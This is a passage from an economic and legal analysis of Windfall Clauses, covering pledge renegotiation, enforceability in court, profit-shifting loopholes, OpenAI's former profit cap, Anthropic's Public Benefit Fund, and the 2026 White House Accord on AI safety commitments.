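Suppose the firms have signed a full pledge and then both learn that the leader is 0.25 ahead. A pledge of 59% would be enough to make the race fully safe. Cutting the pledge to that level raises the leader's payoff from 0.70 to 0.82 and lowers the runner-up's from 0.70 to 0.62. If the leader pays the runner-up 0.10, both are better off. If the lead is 0.5 or more, they can cancel the pledge and share the gain. With such renegotiation, good causes would get about 25% of all windfalls instead of all of them, the same share as under the pledge that shrinks with the lead (own calculation).

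Firms have a joint reason to cut a full pledge whenever donation enmity is more than half of enmity. In the example, this is true only of firms that value a donated dollar at less than 75 cents.

A contract clause that forbids renegotiation doesn't help much, because the parties who wrote it can agree to lift it, so someone who represents the recipients has to hold a veto. This trustee could still allow a reduction when the lead makes it harmless, and ask for something in return.

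When a firm has private information about its chance of a windfall, asking to reduce its pledge can reveal some of that information. In the earlier example, two firms have a 0.6 and a 0.2 chance of a windfall of 100, and each has pledged 10% of it. Halving the pledge saves the strong firm 3 on average and the weak firm 1. If asking loses a firm goodwill worth 2, only the strong firm asks, so a request is evidence of strength. If looking strong is worth more than 1, the weak firm will ask as well (own calculation).

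A rejected request to renegotiate does less damage than a failed first negotiation. While a full pledge binds both firms, neither cares which of them wins, so news about a rival's strength gives neither a reason to cut precautions. The organiser should therefore keep the old pledge in force until someone has verified the lead. If the pledge lapsed automatically when talks began, it would stop protecting against cuts in precautions just as the firms learned about a rival's strength.

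### Loopholes worth trillions

So far, firms have kept the contracts they could not get out of. The AI safety researcher Jan Leike doubted in 2020 that they would keep a windfall clause. He argued that if a firm made $11 trillion in a year and the clause claimed most of it, the firm could rationally spend up to $10 trillion to avoid that year's payment. The drafters have to work before anyone knows whether a windfall will come and would have perhaps $10 million even on a generous budget, so the firm could outspend them by a million to one.

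Leike looked for precedents and found none close to that ratio. In the "McLibel" case, two campaigners with about £30,000 defended themselves for years against McDonald's, which reportedly spent several million dollars. The ratio was less than a thousand to one, and the campaigners lost. In the American tobacco settlement, worth $206 billion over 25 years, the states' lawyers earned more than $8 billion in fees, so the two sides were much more evenly matched.

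His figures overstate the amount at stake under the 2020 schedule. If gross world product were $110 trillion, a firm with $11 trillion in profit would owe about $2 trillion (own calculation), and the ratio would still be 200,000 to one.

A better reply is that legal spending has diminishing returns. After the best lawyers have made the best arguments, another billion dollars is unlikely to change the judge's mind. The recipients also do not have to depend on the drafters' budget, because a claim worth trillions would attract lawyers willing to work for a share of it, as the tobacco claims did. But good lawyers cannot fix a gap that the drafters left in the clause decades earlier, and a firm that foresees the windfall before anyone else does has time to exploit such a gap.

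### What a court would award

A court might also find a breach and award very little. English courts usually award damages that put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. They count only losses that both sides could have regarded as reasonably likely when they signed, and they ignore chances that are merely speculative.

A court has little to speculate about when a firm has earned a windfall and refuses to pay, but a breach before the windfall is much harder to deal with. Suppose a firm's main shareholder privately thinks that one business unit has an 80% chance of producing a windfall. The firm sells the unit to a company that never signed the clause, takes that company's shares as payment and passes them to its own shareholders. The shareholders keep the prospect of a windfall, but it would no longer go to the firm bound by the pledge. To undo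 the sale, a charity would have to show what the unit was really worth, that the firm knew its worth, and that the buyer acted in bad faith.

Private information makes such a breach profitable. In the 2020 proposal's example, the pledge had an expected cost of about $649 million, but a firm whose private information pointed to better prospects could put it at roughly $170 billion. If a court accepted the public estimate, the firm could pay about $649 million to escape an obligation it expected to cost $170 billion.

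Drafters have several possible fixes, none of them secure:

- A panel of experts, chosen in advance, could estimate the chance of a windfall in place of a judge. The firm would press for sceptics, and it would still know more than the panel.
- The contract could state that a windfall is not mere speculation. A court might strike this out as a penalty, because it would make the firm pay billions for breaking a promise that would probably have cost it nothing.
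- The recipients could give the firm something in return for its pledge. English courts will not order anyone to carry out a promise given for nothing.
- The contract could name performance, rather than damages, as the main remedy. Judges guard their discretion here, so the term might only discourage a breach.
- The firm could promise a special class of shares. Courts are more willing to order someone to hand over a thing that money cannot replace, and shares that anyone can buy on an exchange do not qualify.

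The special shares look the most useful because the firm could issue them when it signs, so the recipients would already own something instead of having to sue for it. The rule on penalties could also make a large exit fee unenforceable. But that rule applies to sums due for breaking a contract, so drafters could present the fee as the price of a right to leave.

No court has ruled on a Windfall Clause, and other countries' laws differ in detail.

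### Profits that do not appear in the accounts

Even an honest court would need a profit figure to which it could apply the percentage. The 2020 schedule uses profit before tax, and large companies have long experience of shifting profit to where it costs them least. An AI firm could license its models cheaply to an affiliate abroad and let the affiliate book the earnings. Counting the whole group's worldwide profit would prevent this, unless the same shareholders owned the affiliate directly rather than through the firm. The firm could also avoid ever reporting a windfall by spending its profits on computing power every year.

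Reported profit can mislead without any manipulation. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's share-offering documents, explains that Anthropic reported a loss of about $80 billion because its value had risen. It had issued notes that would convert into shares, and accounting rules made it record the increase in their value as a cost. Yet it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. A windfall clause based on reported profit would have counted the company's success as a large loss.

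A pledge of shares avoids much of this, because a share is a claim on the firm's value, whatever results its accountants report for the year. But the pledge does not help if the valuable business leaves the firm.

### OpenAI's cap on investors' returns

OpenAI's profit cap was the closest thing to a Windfall Clause that a leading developer has adopted. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and in 2019 created a company that could take outside investment. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Later investors were to have lower limits.

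The nonprofit's claim therefore depended on OpenAI being extremely successful, like the steep forms of payment in the auction research. The timing was also close to that of an early clause, because nobody in 2019 had much evidence about who would build transformative AI, although OpenAI's staff knew more about their work than outsiders did. The cap bound only OpenAI, whatever its rivals did, unlike the clause in the model.

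OpenAI's cap on returns lasted six years. In October 2025 OpenAI restructured, and investors and staff received ordinary shares with no limit on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26% in the company, and that stake was then worth around $130 billion. It also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and it kept the power to appoint the company's directors.

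The exchange gave the foundation more if the company's value stays in an ordinary range and less if it becomes extraordinarily high. Suppose, for illustration, that the caps had let investors take the first $1 trillion of value and left the rest to the nonprofit. At a value of $500 billion, the nonprofit would have had nothing, compared with $130 billion now. At $5 trillion, it would have had $4 trillion, compared with $1.3 trillion before any shares from the warrant. The nonprofit would get the same amount under both arrangements at a value of about $1.35 trillion (own calculation).

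In May 2025 OpenAI said that its profit cap had made sense when one developer seemed likely to dominate, but no longer did now that there were many strong developers. Part of the money the Japanese investor SoftBank had promised also depended on the restructuring that would remove the cap. OpenAI knew far more than the public about its unreleased models by then, but that alone is not evidence that private knowledge led to the decision.

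This case is a reason to doubt that early pledges last, because the parties rewrote the cap before it had produced a payment. It also supports giving someone outside the firm a veto. An ordinary contract between companies would have had no outside supervisor, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware oversee charities there, and they examined the plan and obtained commitments before letting it proceed.

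OpenAI has not yet published a prospectus that would let outsiders study the new arrangement in detail. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) report in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* that OpenAI plans to offer shares to the public in 2027, and that the foundation pledged $1 billion earlier in 2026 to expand its grant-making.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October 2026 Anthropic announced a different kind of pledge, a new fund that would receive 5% of the company's shares, subject to stockholder approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund might make large donations to charities or pay particular groups directly, such as workers harmed by AI. The company ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political gifts.

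The approval condition soon became unclear. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) compares the announcement with the registration statement Anthropic filed eight days later, and quotes the company as saying it had already contributed 846,840,960 shares. Anthropic did not mention a vote in the filing, and Token Runner could not establish whether one had taken place.

The public offering closed on 20 November at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). At that price, the fund's shares were worth about $70 billion. New shares sold in the offering and in a private sale alongside it would have reduced the 5% to roughly 4.6%, if nothing else had changed (own calculation).

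The milestones for later additions are based on the offering price, so the first is $124.50 and the next is $186.75. The closing price must be above the milestone on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, and the average over the last ten days must also be above it. The board may then issue up to 2%, but is not required to.

A yearly profit of 1% of gross world product, the point where a windfall begins, might make the company worth $20 trillion if investors paid 20 times profit. This is about 13 times its value at the offering, enough to pass six milestones. If the board used every opportunity, the fund's stake could then reach around 17% before further dilution. Under the 2020 schedule, a firm with the same profit would owe less than 1% of it (own calculation). So on paper the fund is more generous than the schedule at that point.

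But only the first 5% is in the fund, and the fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. No value leaves the firm until the shares or the proceeds go to someone else. The board decides on distributions until it approves a separate governance structure, and the fund may sell its shares or give them away. According to Pollard and Grantham-Philips, this type of company, unlike an American private foundation, doesn't have to pay out 5% of its assets a year, and it has to disclose less. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told them that the announcement "reflects more of an intention to do things in the future".

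Whoever controls the board therefore controls the fund. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and generally elect a majority of its directors. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), that majority is four of the seven seats. The seven co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the general vote, which is enough to choose the other three. The trust might be the outside guardian that a pledge needs, but Mowshowitz reads the documents as letting the founders and employees together overrule it.

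Anthropic also counts pledges by individuals. Its co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their shares, and about half of its employees take part in a scheme in which the company matches the shares they pledge. The company puts the total, including the fund, at roughly 20% of its shares. The founders' pledges could weaken the incentive to race, because the people in control would keep less after winning. But if each founder chooses the causes, they would still prefer winning to letting a rival's founders choose.

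When Anthropic announced the fund, it had evidence about its research speed that it had withheld from the public version of METR's assessment. The size of the fund depends on the share price, which anyone can see, and on a decision by directors who know more than the market, rather than directly on that evidence. If the directors decline to add shares after a milestone, investors won't know whether they expect the price to rise further or want to keep the shares.

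Anthropic's offering made some private facts public. Mowshowitz reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter, and a business plan that relies on AI improving AI. The company says it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Zinner also reports commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. These figures help an outsider estimate the chance of a windfall, but they don't show how Anthropic's unreleased models compare with anyone else's.

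They also bear on the worry that pledges frighten investors away. Zinner reports that, a month after announcing the fund, Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, and that the shares closed at $88.91 on the day the offering was completed. A 5% pledge evidently did not stop it from raising money. But nobody can observe the price it would have got without the pledge, and a pledge of half its profits would be a much harder test.

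A pledge on this scale would hardly slow a race, even if every firm adopted it. In the two-firm example, disaster risk falls from 22.9% to 22.2% if both firms pledge 5%, and to 20.3% if both pledge 17% (own calculation). Anthropic presented the fund as a way to share wealth, so it is fairer to judge it on that basis.

### A stake for the public

OpenAI's main proposal in 2026 was a "Public Wealth Fund", which it suggested in April. Pollard and Grantham-Philips write that the fund would hold a stake in AI-driven growth across many companies and could pay the returns directly to people, including those who own no investments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also talked to lawmakers from both US parties about giving the public equity in AI companies. Elon Musk promised in October to donate some of his SpaceX shares.

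These are proposals and personal promises, so they do not yet oblige any AI firm to pay. The wealth fund would earn more if the companies it held did well, but its size would depend on who put money or shares into it, and a legislature could change the terms. OpenAI knows more about its prospects than lawmakers do, which matters if it helps set the price of a public stake.

Governments have taken shares in technology companies before. In August 2025 the United States acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, largely in exchange for grants it had already promised.

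A compulsory stake would avoid the selection problem, because strong firms could not refuse. If the public owned the same fraction of every leading developer, it would not need to know which one was ahead. A voluntary sale at a common price would bring the problem back, since the firms with the best privately known prospects would be the least willing to sell.

Giving the public the same share of everything a firm earns would spread the gains but do little to slow the race. In Gan's model, slowing the labs would require giving the public a larger share of the profits that only a winner earns.

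### The White House Accord

The most prominent joint commitment of 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, doesn't require anyone to share a windfall. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on 29 September. As Gan describes it, the accord is voluntary and commits the companies to four layers of safety controls and audits. It sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development.

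Gan expects the audits to reduce risk only to the extent that they lead to more safety work, because each lab would still gain as much from speed. In the model, requiring every lab to use 25% of its computing power for safety, five times the usual share, lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%. Adding a common rule on research lowers it to 4.1%.

Close competitors signed the same accord, as they would need to do with a Windfall Clause. Signing did not require them to reveal how strong they were or give up any profit, and no Chinese developer signed.
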